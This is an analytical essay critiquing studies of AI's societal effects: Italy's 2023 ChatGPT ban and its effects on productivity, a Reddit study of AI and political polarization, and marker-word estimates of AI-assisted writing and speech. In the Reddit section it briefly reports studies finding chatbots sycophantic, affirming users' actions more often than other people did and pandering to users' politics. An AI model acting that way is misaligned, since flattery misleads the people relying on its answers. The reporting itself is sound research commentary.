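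Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of over 36,000 users that did not reproduce the earlier finding that output halved. The ban had no systematic effect on experienced developers, apart from a small decline in routine work such as resolving reported problems. Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. For the first two business days they were about 10% more likely to get something done on GitHub, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that they were slow to recognise, though it may also have distracted them.

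Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found roughly the opposite, with ChatGPT helping novices' productivity most instead of hindering them. They followed 88,022 developers for sixteen weeks and estimate that the ban reduced Italian developers' productivity by 6.4%. Productivity fell 15.2% among novices, the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, and showed no significant change among more experienced developers.

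### Why studies of the same ban disagree

The studies made different choices about whom to compare Italians with, when, and on what:

| Study | Comparison countries | Period | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | Two workdays before the ban and two during it | Whether a developer published a release that day |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | Four workdays before and four during | Whether a developer did any productive work that day |
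| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes each week |

Bonabi and colleagues think four days are too few, because software development goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. This can't be the whole explanation, because their own estimate for the first week of the ban, which includes the four days Kreitmeir and Raschky studied, is already a fall of 7.9%.

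The choice of outcome might matter more, since a developer can be active on more days and still produce less in total, although Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count actions instead of active days. The studies also define inexperience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced half includes people who had been on GitHub for six years, whereas Bonabi and colleagues' novices were the newest quarter. Good Friday fell a week into the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky ended their analysis the day before, while Bonabi and colleagues kept the holiday period and adjusted for the number of working days in each country.

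A more basic problem is that only one country banned ChatGPT, so if Italian developers had a slow April for some other reason, it would look like an effect of the ban. None of the three GitHub studies accounts for changes that affect Italian developers as a group in its margins of error.

The weekly estimates in *Beyond Code* give some idea of how large such movements could be. Italian productivity relative to the comparison group averaged about 5% higher in the first four weeks of the study than in the last four weeks before the ban. ChatGPT was available throughout, so the ban can't have caused this decline. Bonabi and colleagues found no significant differences before the ban and take this as support for parallel trends, but each weekly estimate has a margin of error of seven to nine percentage points, so their test could easily miss a drift of 5%. Measured only against the four weeks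 before the ban, the fall in productivity after it is about 4% instead of 6.4%.

One good reason to think some of the effect is real is that productivity returned to roughly its earlier level once the ban ended, which a steady decline wouldn't explain. The paper also reports that access to ChatGPT increases knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%, but this result doesn't have the same support. Knowledge sharing did not fall significantly when Italians lost ChatGPT, and it rose above its old level after they got it back. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that developers then had spare capacity to help others, but the developers had ChatGPT before the ban too. Some unrelated change in Italy in May seems at least as likely an explanation.

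The ban may have modestly reduced coding output. The evidence on whether novices gained or lost is too contradictory to rely on, and the 50% figure is best ignored.

### Share prices and financial analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues used share prices to estimate what ChatGPT was worth to Italian companies. They classified firms by how many of their tasks ChatGPT could perform or assist with, and compared them with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, shares in the more exposed Italian firms underperformed those in the less exposed ones by about 9%. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

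A 9% fall in value is far too large for the loss of a tool for four weeks. If a firm is worth fifteen years of profits, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by only about 0.6%. Investors may have feared that the ban would last or that stricter regulation would follow. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why the exposed firms' share prices had not recovered two months after ChatGPT returned. If so, the fall reflects expectations about Italian regulation at least as much as the usefulness of ChatGPT. It could also reflect unrelated bad news for the same kinds of Italian firms.

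Their later article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), makes a better comparison, between financial analysts in Italy and foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. The analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. News about a company reaches both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference, although a holiday in Italy could. Bertomeu and colleagues also ran analysts' reports through software that detects AI-generated text and found signs that the analysts in Italy were using AI less. The GitHub studies had no such check on whether the ban changed anyone's use of ChatGPT.

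### How people got around the ban

Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky, in their first paper, compared Italy with other EU countries using a version of synthetic control. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale, and the excess faded over the next three days. The number of Italians using hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9% that week.

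If 40% of Italian developers had used ChatGPT and half of them kept using it through a VPN (both figures are invented), the ban would have reduced use by 20 percentage points instead of 40, and a study would need four times as many people to detect the effect. Bertomeu and colleagues note that employees of large companies often can't install a VPN on the company network, so the ban probably affected them more than independent programmers.

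Setting up a VPN also takes time. Kreitmeir and Raschky originally thought that releases dropped briefly because developers were busy finding a way around the block. The ban could therefore have reduced output even if ChatGPT had done nothing for productivity.

To account for VPN use, Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the first week of the ban, when they thought few people would have had a VPN, and got similar results. But searches for VPNs surged that week, so the check is weak.

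The researchers also disagree about which rival chatbots were available during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither was available in Italy, since Bard reached the European Union in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Bertomeu and colleagues also date Bard's arrival to July 2023. GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant, kept working. Bonabi and colleagues found similar effects in programming languages that Copilot supported and in those it didn't, which suggests that few developers switched to it.

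### Why the ban shows little about trust or polarization

A programmer who loses access to a coding tool may work more slowly that same afternoon, and GitHub records the change. Trust in courts or hostility towards a political party can take years to change, and nobody measures either daily. A yearly survey might not have interviewed anyone in Italy in April 2023, while ChatGPT was blocked there.

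Even a perfect daily survey would have found little effect from Italy's ban. In the model of monthly pushes, which uses an invented push of 0.005 sd, a month without ChatGPT leaves a user 0.005 sd from where they would otherwise have been. If one Italian in ten had been using it for politics, which seems high for four months after its launch, the national average would have moved by 0.0005 sd. In the earlier example of two countries, the countries' unrelated movements typically added 0.07 sd of error, 140 times as much.

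The ban also took ChatGPT away from people who already had it, so even a longer ban could have missed effects that persist after removal. Some effects in the trial on X seem to have persisted in this way.

### Why AI offers few better cases

A slow, staggered launch would be far more informative, but ChatGPT became available in most of the world at nearly the same time. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the exceptions. These countries are poor comparisons for a study of political attitudes in Italy or the United States. Their governments restrict what people can read, and many people there would be reluctant to tell a pollster that they distrust the authorities.

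The late arrival of Bard and Claude in Europe looks more promising as a natural experiment because it affected some rich democracies and not others. But comparing countries with and without Bard would mostly measure the effect of adding a second chatbot, since Europeans already had ChatGPT. Students had very few close substitutes for Facebook when it was spreading through colleges. Someone who lost access to ChatGPT in 2026 could switch to another chatbot within minutes or read the AI-written answers in a search engine, so a new ban on one product would change people's exposure to AI much less than the Italian ban did.

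Outages come without warning and have nothing to do with politics. For example, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on 20 March 2023 after a flaw exposed some users' chat histories. A worldwide outage leaves no unaffected country for comparison, but researchers can compare heavy users with light users if the two groups would otherwise have behaved similarly over the same hours. That could show how much code or text people produce with AI, but a few hours is much too short to change how much they trust the courts.

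Exposure through other people is a harder problem. In April 2023, an Italian without ChatGPT could still read posts and articles that people abroad had written with it. Facebook's staggered launch had less of this problem, because most of a student's friends in 2004 probably attended the same college and got access at the same time. If AI-generated text changes the exposed country and the comparison country equally, the difference-in-differences estimate is zero. To detect a change that everyone shares, researchers have to compare the years before chatbots with the years after, as one study did with political discussion on Reddit.

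## Political discussion on Reddit before and after ChatGPT

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, claim to have detected a population-level effect of ChatGPT on political debate. They studied r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, and report that after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, liberals there wrote more liberal comments, conservatives wrote more conservative ones, and both became more polite. The study is a working paper from the business school HEC Paris, with results detailed enough for readers to check much of the reasoning.

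### How the study worked

Every American on the forum got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there was no unexposed group to compare them with. Wang and colleagues used the same forum a year earlier instead, in a difference-in-differences design:

effect = (winter 2022–23 − autumn 2022) − (winter 2021–22 − autumn 2021)

Autumn here means September to November, and winter means December to February. Subtracting the earlier year removes anything that happens every winter.

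The data are 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 authors who each commented at least once between 1 June and 1 December 2021. This restriction excludes newcomers, who can change a forum's politics. University of Toronto's *Influx of right-wing users led to much greater Reddit polarization* describes this happening on Reddit before the 2016 election.

To measure political slant, Wang and colleagues used phrases that one party said more often than the other in the 2021 Congressional Record, such as "gun violence" and "voting rights act" for Democrats and "gas prices" and "illegal immigration" for Republicans. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) based on the phrases in it. They then classified authors as liberal-leaning if their comments from June to December 2021 averaged below zero, and conservative-leaning if above.

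After the launch, the slant of liberal-leaning users' comments fell by 0.0030 relative to the year before, and that of conservative-leaning users' comments rose by 0.0026. The slant of comments by users in the middle hardly changed. The standard deviation of slant is 0.035, so these shifts are 0.09 and 0.07 sd. Wang and colleagues call them substantial because a shift of 0.003 would move a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. But at least half of all comments score exactly zero, presumably because they contain none of the phrases, so even a tiny shift would move a median comment past many others.

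The slant score is also a poor guide to what an individual comment argues. A liberal who complains about gas prices, for example, scores as conservative. Wang and colleagues compared their phrase-based scores with those of seven machine-learning classifiers. All seven agreed with the phrase-based scores in direction, but each explained less than 0.1% of the variation in them. The method also attributes 3.5 million comments to conservative-leaning authors and 2.2 million to liberal-leaning ones, although Reddit has a reputation for leaning left.

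Hostility fell by about 0.004 in both groups, or 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations. Toxicity fell by about 0.002, which is less than 0.01 standard deviations and significant only at the 10% level.

### What else happened that autumn

Comparing two years doesn't remove the effects of events that happened in only one of them, and several political events in the US happened around ChatGPT's launch. Elon Musk took over Twitter on 27 October 2022. The midterm elections were on 8 November, and Donald Trump announced a new presidential campaign a week later. On 19 December a House committee referred Trump for criminal prosecution, and in January Republicans took control of the House after a long fight over who would be Speaker.

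Wang and colleagues tested for an effect of the midterms by treating election day as ChatGPT's launch date and using only data up to the real launch. Both groups' comments became very slightly more liberal, so the election doesn't seem to have pushed the two sides apart in its first three weeks. The test can't rule out slower effects, such as those of the new Republican majority. They also found a brief shift to the right in the third week after the launch, which they attribute to Trump's referral. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, a single news story can visibly move the measure.

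They did not test whether Musk's takeover of Twitter affected the results. Leaving out new authors helps, but people who came over from Twitter could still have changed what the existing authors were replying to.

The margins of error don't cover any of this, because they don't account for shocks that affect the whole forum at once. To account for such shocks, the study has only one winter with ChatGPT and one without.

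### Regression to the mean

The comparison year creates a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues don't discuss it, and no published critique seems to raise it, so the argument below is an inference from the numbers in their tables.

People picked for an extreme score tend to score closer to the average next time, because luck contributed to the first score. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Suppose 1,000 people hold the same moderate views and each writes one comment per season. Half the time the comment happens to mention gun violence and scores −1, and the other half it mentions gas prices and scores +1.

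1. A researcher sorts people by their comments from autumn 2021. About 500 "liberals" average −1 and about 500 "conservatives" average +1, a gap of 2.
2. In winter everyone writes another comment, again at random. Both groups now average about 0, so the gap has shrunk by 2.
3. In autumn 2022 both groups still average 0, and in the winter after ChatGPT's launch they do so again. The gap has changed by 0.
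4. Difference-in-differences gives 0 − (−2) = +2.

ChatGPT seems to have driven the groups two points apart, although nobody changed their views or even their writing habits.

The Reddit study has the same structure. Wang and colleagues classified authors by their comments from June to December 2021, and the comparison year's "before" period, September to November 2021, lies entirely inside that window. The other three periods lie outside it. Adding up the published coefficients shows how each group's average slant differed from its level in autumn 2021, with positive numbers meaning more conservative:

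| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 (used to classify authors) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winter 2021–22 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 | −0.0058 |
| Autumn 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 | −0.0063 |
| Winter 2022–23 (after the launch) | +0.0042 | −0.0023 | −0.0065 |

The gap between the two groups shrank by 0.0058 as soon as the classification window closed, then barely changed. It did not widen when ChatGPT launched. The reported polarization comes almost entirely from the two groups converging a year before the launch.

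Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge this, listing as a limitation that their result is a deviation from the previous year's pattern rather than an absolute divergence. Their reading requires that, without ChatGPT, the two sides would have drawn together in the winter of 2022–23 as they had the winter before. That is reasonable if the two sides draw together every winter. But one of their robustness checks includes the winter of 2020–21, when liberal-leaning authors moved by only −0.0003 and conservative-leaning authors by −0.0001. That was the winter of a presidential election and the attack on the Capitol, so it isn't an ideal comparison, but it shows no sign of a regular winter convergence.

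### Whether the paper's tests answer the problem

Besides the election test, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with two false launch dates from before ChatGPT existed. If the method works, these tests should show roughly no effect.

With the launch date moved a year earlier, to November 2021, liberal-leaning authors appeared to become more conservative by 0.0033 and conservative-leaning authors more liberal by 0.0030. These false effects are as large as the main result but in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues take this reversal as evidence that an earlier trend towards polarization does not explain their finding. The reversal does count against such a trend, but regression to the mean also predicts it, because the period used to classify authors now ends at the pretended launch.

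Moving the assumed launch date six months earlier, to 30 May 2022, gave false effects of 0.0036 and 0.0020, again in the reverse direction. This puts the comparison date at 30 May 2021, two days before the classification window opens, so the comparison year's groups diverge abruptly at that point. In the election test, both halves of the comparison year lie inside the window, so regression to the mean should produce almost no effect, and the measured effects were small.

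The weekly results also can't distinguish an effect of the launch from regression to the mean. They show little movement before the launch and a sudden jump after it, which would normally be good evidence that the launch was responsible. But the window closed on 1 December 2021, one day after the date that stands in for the launch in the comparison year, so regression to the mean would produce a jump in the same week.

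Averages vary more by chance for people who write little. The reported shifts are about four times as large among people with fewer than about twenty comments in the window as among more active commenters. Wang and colleagues think this is because occasional commenters were more likely to use ChatGPT, and point out that these people's comments also became longer and more machine-like relative to the year before. But the length of their comments changed by less than 0.2 words when ChatGPT launched, whereas it had dropped by about three words a year earlier, when the window closed. That drop probably occurred because longer comments have more room for partisan phrases, so an occasional commenter who got a partisan label had probably just written an unusually long comment.

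Chance also accounts for more of an extreme score than of a moderate one. Wang and colleagues split each side into thirds and found that the most extreme third of liberal-leaning authors shifted by 0.0146, while the most centrist third shifted by 0.0007. In the year ChatGPT launched, the extreme third moved 0.0004 towards the centre.

The vocabulary could add to the problem. A list from the 2021 Congressional Record includes phrases such as "trillion infrastructure bill", which people had much more reason to use in autumn 2021 than after the bill became law. As such phrases drop out of use, both sides' scores move towards zero even if opinions stay the same.

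ChatGPT may still have pushed the sides apart on the forum while something else pulled them together, but the study doesn't provide evidence that it did. Wang and colleagues could largely remove the problem by classifying authors separately for each year, using comments from June to August 2021 for the first comparison and from June to August 2022 for the second. Any regression to the mean would then affect both years about equally.

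### How much of the forum ChatGPT wrote

ChatGPT could have changed the average comment within three months only if people used it a lot or if its comments were very different from human-written ones. Wang and colleagues estimate use with an OpenAI detector that gives each comment a "human probability". They label the 30% with the lowest scores as AI-assisted.

This rule labels 30% of comments as AI-assisted, however many people used ChatGPT. It would do the same in a sample from 2021, and nine of the twelve months in this sample predate ChatGPT's launch. An earlier version of the paper instead used a fixed cut-off, counting every comment with a human probability below 30% as ChatGPT's. The median comment scores only 16.5%, so that rule would label more than half of the comments as ChatGPT's.

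The detector can't reliably pick out individual AI-written comments. Wang and colleagues cite a comment whose author openly credits ChatGPT. The detector gave it a 13% probability of being human-written, barely below the median for the whole sample. The detector appears to be one OpenAI built to recognise text by GPT-2, a model from 2019. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested an OpenAI detector of that kind on a mixture of human text and text from newer models, and it was right only 61.5% of the time.

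Reddit comments are also very short, so any detector has little text to analyze. The median in Wang and colleagues' sample is 21 words. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) discarded every text shorter than 250 tokens (somewhat under 200 words) because detection is less reliable below that length. They also counted a text as machine-written only if their own detector assigned it at least 99% confidence.

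On that cautious count, the machine-written share of long comments on r/politics peaked at 1.28% in September 2023, ten months after the launch. Forums for political and other discussion had some of the lowest shares on Reddit, and La Cava and colleagues suggest that people go there to express their own views. Sun and colleagues used a much better detector and found that the share of Reddit comments flagged as AI-generated rose only from 1.31% to 2.45% between January 2022 and July 2024. That detector wrongly flags about 1.7% of human comments on Reddit, so the 1.31% could all be errors. On Medium, a site for essays, the flagged share rose from under 2% to 37%.

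A simple equation connects these shares to the reported shift:

shift in the average = share of comments that are AI-assisted × how far each one differs from the author's usual slant

If 1% of comments are AI-assisted, each has to be 0.3 points more partisan than its author's other comments to move the average by 0.003. That is a difference of more than eight standard deviations. With a share of 5%, the required difference is still large, at 0.06 points or 1.7 standard deviations. It is modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations, only if the share is close to the assumed 30%.

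Careful detectors miss some AI text. People can also put ChatGPT's arguments in their own words and change how others write. So AI's true influence could be larger than the detected share, but it would have to be many times larger.

### The explanation from echoing

Wang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT polarizes the forum through sycophancy. They paired each reply with the post or comment it answered, and compared the reply's slant with its author's average in the three months before the launch. Replies labelled as AI-assisted moved further towards the slant of the text they answered than replies labelled as human. This shift makes a liberal's reply more liberal when it answers another liberal and more moderate when it answers a conservative. The researchers conclude that the first effect outweighs the second.

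Chatbots can be sycophantic. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Science* in which they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, and the 2026 preprint *AI Pandering* found that they pander to users' politics, most strongly when the user is extreme. In both studies the chatbot sided with its user, who on Reddit is the person writing the reply. If a liberal pastes in a conservative's post and asks for an answer, a sycophantic chatbot should therefore produce a strong liberal rebuttal, but Wang and colleagues found that such replies drifted towards the conservative.

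The pattern could arise without any AI. Comments with low human probabilities tend to be longer, and a long reply in a thread about gun violence will probably repeat the phrase "gun violence", whoever wrote it. Running the same comparison on replies from 2021 would test this. If the lowest-scoring comments repeated phrases from their threads just as much in 2021, ChatGPT didn't cause the pattern.

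### The fall in hostility

The fall in hostility is better evidence of a real change. Wang and colleagues did not sort authors by hostility, so regression to the mean is much less of a concern. Hostility also fell during the winter ChatGPT launched, whereas it had stayed almost level the winter before.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT caused the fall in hostility. Hostility fell about three times as much among active authors as among occasional ones, even though occasional authors are supposed to be the main users of ChatGPT. It also fell in comments labelled as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the tone of the forum and other people adapted to it. That is possible, but if only one or two comments in a hundred came from ChatGPT, they would have had to influence everyone else very quickly.

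Hostility may instead have fallen because the election campaign ended and people calmed down. The averages don't clearly support this explanation, because the forum was no more hostile during the campaign than in the autumn of 2021. With only two winters to compare, it is hard to tell how much hostility varies by chance from year to year.

The result also provides little evidence of a change in affective polarization, the difference between how people treat allies and opponents. Conservative-leaning authors' hostility fell by 0.0058 when they replied to other conservatives and by 0.0055 when they replied to liberals, so they became slightly more civil to both groups and the difference barely changed.

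Nobody seems to have repeated the study on another platform. Research at MIT on 67 million tweets and 30 million Reddit comments by partisan users, journalists and politicians found that animosity towards the other side rose consistently between 2010 and 2023. A small dip on one forum over one winter could easily occur during that rise, and researchers would need several more winters of data to tell whether it lasted.

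## Words that spread from AI into writing and speech

Changes in vocabulary are the easiest population-level effect of AI to attribute, because language models use some words much more often than people did before. Early versions of ChatGPT, for example, used "delve", "intricate" and "meticulous" far more than people did. Researchers use such words, called *marker words*, to trace changes in a whole population's writing back to AI. Politeness is harder to attribute, because the author of a polite Reddit comment may have been influenced by ChatGPT or just relieved that an election was over.

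Researchers can identify marker words without looking at which words later spread. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, had GPT models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT, then compared the vocabulary before and after. When GPT-3.5-turbo edited scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold. If ChatGPT is changing how people write, the words it adds should become more common soon after its launch in November 2022, and words it uses no more often than people do should not. Events such as elections, which can make people angrier, would not explain a rise in words like "delve".

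### Counting excess words

During the Covid pandemic, statisticians estimated the death toll by comparing actual deaths with the number they would have expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, did the same with words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024:

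1. For each word, calculate the share of each year's abstracts that contain it.
2. Extend the trend from 2021 to 2022 in a straight line to 2024. This is the counterfactual. It leaves out 2023, when ChatGPT might already have had an effect.
3. Subtract the expected share from the actual share in 2024.

"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

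Vocabulary changes for other reasons too, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for earlier years. In 2021, at the height of the pandemic, 190 words were unusually frequent, compared with 454 in 2024. Almost all the 2021 words were about content, such as "remdesivir", whereas most of the 2024 words were style words that could appear in a paper on any subject. Two-thirds of these style words were verbs. A new research topic can't easily explain why words like "showcasing" became more common in so many fields.

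If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than it would have been without AI, then AI must have affected at least 5.2% of abstracts. Kobak and colleagues got a higher minimum by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rare words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "notably", gave 13.4%. They concluded that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. The true share must be higher, because some AI-edited abstracts contain none of these words and others contain one that the author would have used anyway.

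This method can't distinguish an author who used AI from one who picked up "crucial" by reading other people's AI-edited papers. Kobak and colleagues expect such copying to be much rarer and slower. If copying was common, the 13.5% estimate could overstate how many authors used AI, but the extra words would still be an effect of AI on how scientists write.

### From a minimum to an estimate

The newest update suggests that the minimum was far below the true figure. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed 1.19 million open-access papers and improved the calculation. For example, from the trend between 2018 and 2022, they expected 33% of abstracts in December 2025 to contain the word "these", but 50% did.

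The simple minimum for the share of abstracts affected by AI is the gap of 17 percentage points. But 33 of every 100 abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so AI could add the word only to the other 67. It appeared in 17 of those, so AI must have affected at least 17/67 of them, or about 25%. If authors who would have written "these" anyway were equally likely to use AI, the same percentage applies to all abstracts.

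Even 25% is too low if AI-edited abstracts don't always contain "these". The general formula is:

share using AI = (observed − expected) / (frequency in AI-assisted texts − expected)

If, hypothetically, 70% of AI-assisted abstracts contained the word, the share would be 0.17/0.37, or 46%. Nobody knows the real frequency for a single word, so Holzwarth and colleagues chose sets of marker words large enough that nearly every AI-assisted text should contain at least one, and set the frequency to 100%.

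By this method, authors used AI on 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. The December figure for full papers was 89%, which counts any paper with some AI-assisted writing, so much of the text may still be the authors' own. Among random 255-word passages, 68% of those from Discussion sections and 32% of those from Methods sections had AI-assisted writing.

The 89% may be too high. For 2025 as a whole, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 77% for all papers, but only 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest. These figures can't all be right, because the overall share must lie between the other two. The researchers note that some country figures may be too low because they didn't tailor the word list to each country.

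The overall figure could also be too high, for a reason they don't discuss. Authors outside English-speaking countries used marker words less before ChatGPT and seem to use AI more. This breaks the assumption that AI use is unrelated to how an author would otherwise have written. In an invented example, half of all papers come from a group in which 90% would contain a marker word without AI and 37% are AI-assisted. In the other half, the figures are 70% and 72%. The true overall share is 54.5%, but the formula gives 63%. The gap between observed and expected frequency doesn't have this problem, so the 13.5% for 2024 remains a valid minimum.

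The estimates also depend on a straight line fitted to five years of data and extended for three more. Surveys provide an independent check. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing. Most biomedical papers now likely involve some AI-assisted writing, but the exact share is uncertain.

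### Treating a body of text as a mixture

Another method uses samples of AI-written text instead of extrapolating a trend. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, treat the sentences in a body of text as a mixture:

observed text = αQ + (1 − α)P

P is the pattern of word use in human text, Q is the pattern in AI text, and α is the share of sentences that AI has substantially modified. Liang and colleagues measured P in papers from before ChatGPT and Q in text they generated with a language model. They then chose the α that best fit the words in newer papers.

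For example, suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human sentences, 10% of AI sentences, and 2.8% of the sentences in this year's papers. Then α is (2.8 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 20%. This estimate doesn't require classifying individual sentences, which detectors do badly, as the Reddit study's 30% rule showed. The real method combines many words, which makes the estimate much more precise.

To test the method, Liang and colleagues assembled collections of text from 2022 with known AI shares from 0% to 25%. The estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. They then applied the method to 1.1 million papers. In computer science abstracts, the estimated AI share, α, rose from 2.4% in November 2022, which is about what false positives would produce, to 22.5% in September 2024. In mathematics it reached only 7.7%.

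The weak point is Q. If authors prompt their chatbots differently from the researchers, "pivotal" might appear in only 5.5% of their AI sentences. The same 2.8% would then imply an α of 40% instead of 20%. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 that generated their AI text differently and arrived at estimates of 35% and 18%. The test with known shares doesn't rule out this error, because the researchers presumably generated its AI sentences the same way as those they used to measure Q.

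The published estimates for science look inconsistent partly because they count different things:

| Study | Text | Date | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% | Abstracts |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts (open access) | 2024 | 31% | Abstracts |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers (open access) | December 2025 | 89% | Papers with any AI-assisted writing |
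| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | 22.5% | Sentences |

The mixture method also works outside science. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports estimates for 687,241 US consumer complaints about financial companies, 537,413 corporate press releases, 304 million job postings and 15,919 United Nations press releases. It estimates that by late 2024, AI had written or modified about 18% of the text in complaints, up to 24% in corporate press releases, nearly 14% in UN press releases and just under 10% in small firms' job postings.

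Growth in these texts seemed to level off in 2024. Either most people who wanted AI help already had it, or the method was worse at recognising text from newer models. The estimated share in biomedical papers kept rising throughout 2025, which makes the second explanation more plausible. But scientists may have taken up AI later than press officers.

### From writing to speech

Marker words can appear often in a person's writing without entering their vocabulary, because the person may have pasted in a chatbot's text. People can't do that in unscripted speech, so if they start saying "delve" more often, they have probably picked up the word.

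In a June 2025 version of their study, Yakura and colleagues analysed 740,249 hours of speech from 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes. They found an abrupt rise in "delve", "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" after ChatGPT's launch. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024), Geng, Chen and colleagues had earlier reported a similar rise in words such as "significant" in about 1,000 presentations at machine-learning conferences.

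But academics often prepare their talks in writing, so some may have been reading AI-written text aloud. In a 2026 revision, Yakura and colleagues moved the YouTube talks to an appendix and based the main analysis on 824,634 podcast episodes (737,083 hours) that they screened for unscripted conversation.

Yakura and colleagues compared words with other words rather than comparing countries. They built a synthetic control for "delve" from words whose combined trend had matched its own in the six years before ChatGPT's launch. They left out the 20 words closest to "delve" in meaning, because if people started saying "delve" instead of "explore", the fall in "explore" would make the rise in "delve" look larger than it was. They also excluded words that ChatGPT overuses or avoids, then chose the 100 remaining words whose earlier trends were most similar to that of "delve".

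In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than its synthetic control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's launch (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis for 100 comparison words, none departed as sharply from its own control. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly, and two clearly declined. The researchers found no such rise when they reran the analysis using various earlier dates as the launch date.

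The evidence for the wider public is much weaker. Use of "delve" rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the result for education wasn't quite statistically significant. Its use rose by only 9% in a sample of podcasts from all categories and fell by 7% in sports podcasts.

### Whether people adopted the words

Yakura and colleagues have two main arguments that speakers had picked up the words and weren't reading them from a script. One is that they screened the episodes. Each episode had to have at least two speakers who took turns, and software trained on human ratings had to classify the speech as spontaneous from signs such as hesitations and filler words. The software was about 90% accurate.

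Both filters examined only the middle of each episode, but the word counts appear to cover all of it. A host could read out an introduction written by ChatGPT and then talk spontaneously, and the episode would count if the introduction contained a single "delve". If, hypothetically, 2% of episodes contained the word before, a 44% rise would add less than one episode in a hundred, so it wouldn't take many hosts to produce it. Yakura and colleagues could test this by dropping the first few minutes of every episode.

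The other evidence comes from an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot described images using one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. Participants then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles before describing new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

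So people pick up words from a chatbot without realising it. But participants already knew both words. They had just played a game in which the chatbot's word identified the right picture, and they were describing pictures for a future player of the same game, so they had a good reason to keep using a term that had worked. The experiment doesn't show that they would still prefer "mug" a month later, or that people who read "delve" in a chatbot's answers start saying it to their friends.

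Podcasters may also have picked up "delve" from AI-edited articles, or from one another, without using a chatbot much. This hardly matters for a population-level effect, since the word would still have spread because of AI. But ChatGPT may have changed the use of some comparison words too, so the study measures only how much more the use of the favoured words changed than that of the comparison words.

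### How the markers fade

The rise in "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024. In the last six months of the data, up to April 2026, the word was 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the sample from all categories. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid "delve" once it had a reputation as an AI word. A researcher who compared only 2022 with 2026 might conclude that ChatGPT had made the word less popular. That could be true, but the comparison would miss the earlier rise.

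Models have changed too. The odds ratio for "delve" in edited abstracts fell from about 380 with GPT-3.5-turbo to 100 with GPT-4-turbo and 40 with GPT-4o. With GPT-5 it was 0.7, so the model removed the word more often than it added it. GPT-5 also no longer overuses most of the other words that early models did. If everyone switched to such a model, counting those words would make it look as if people had stopped using AI.

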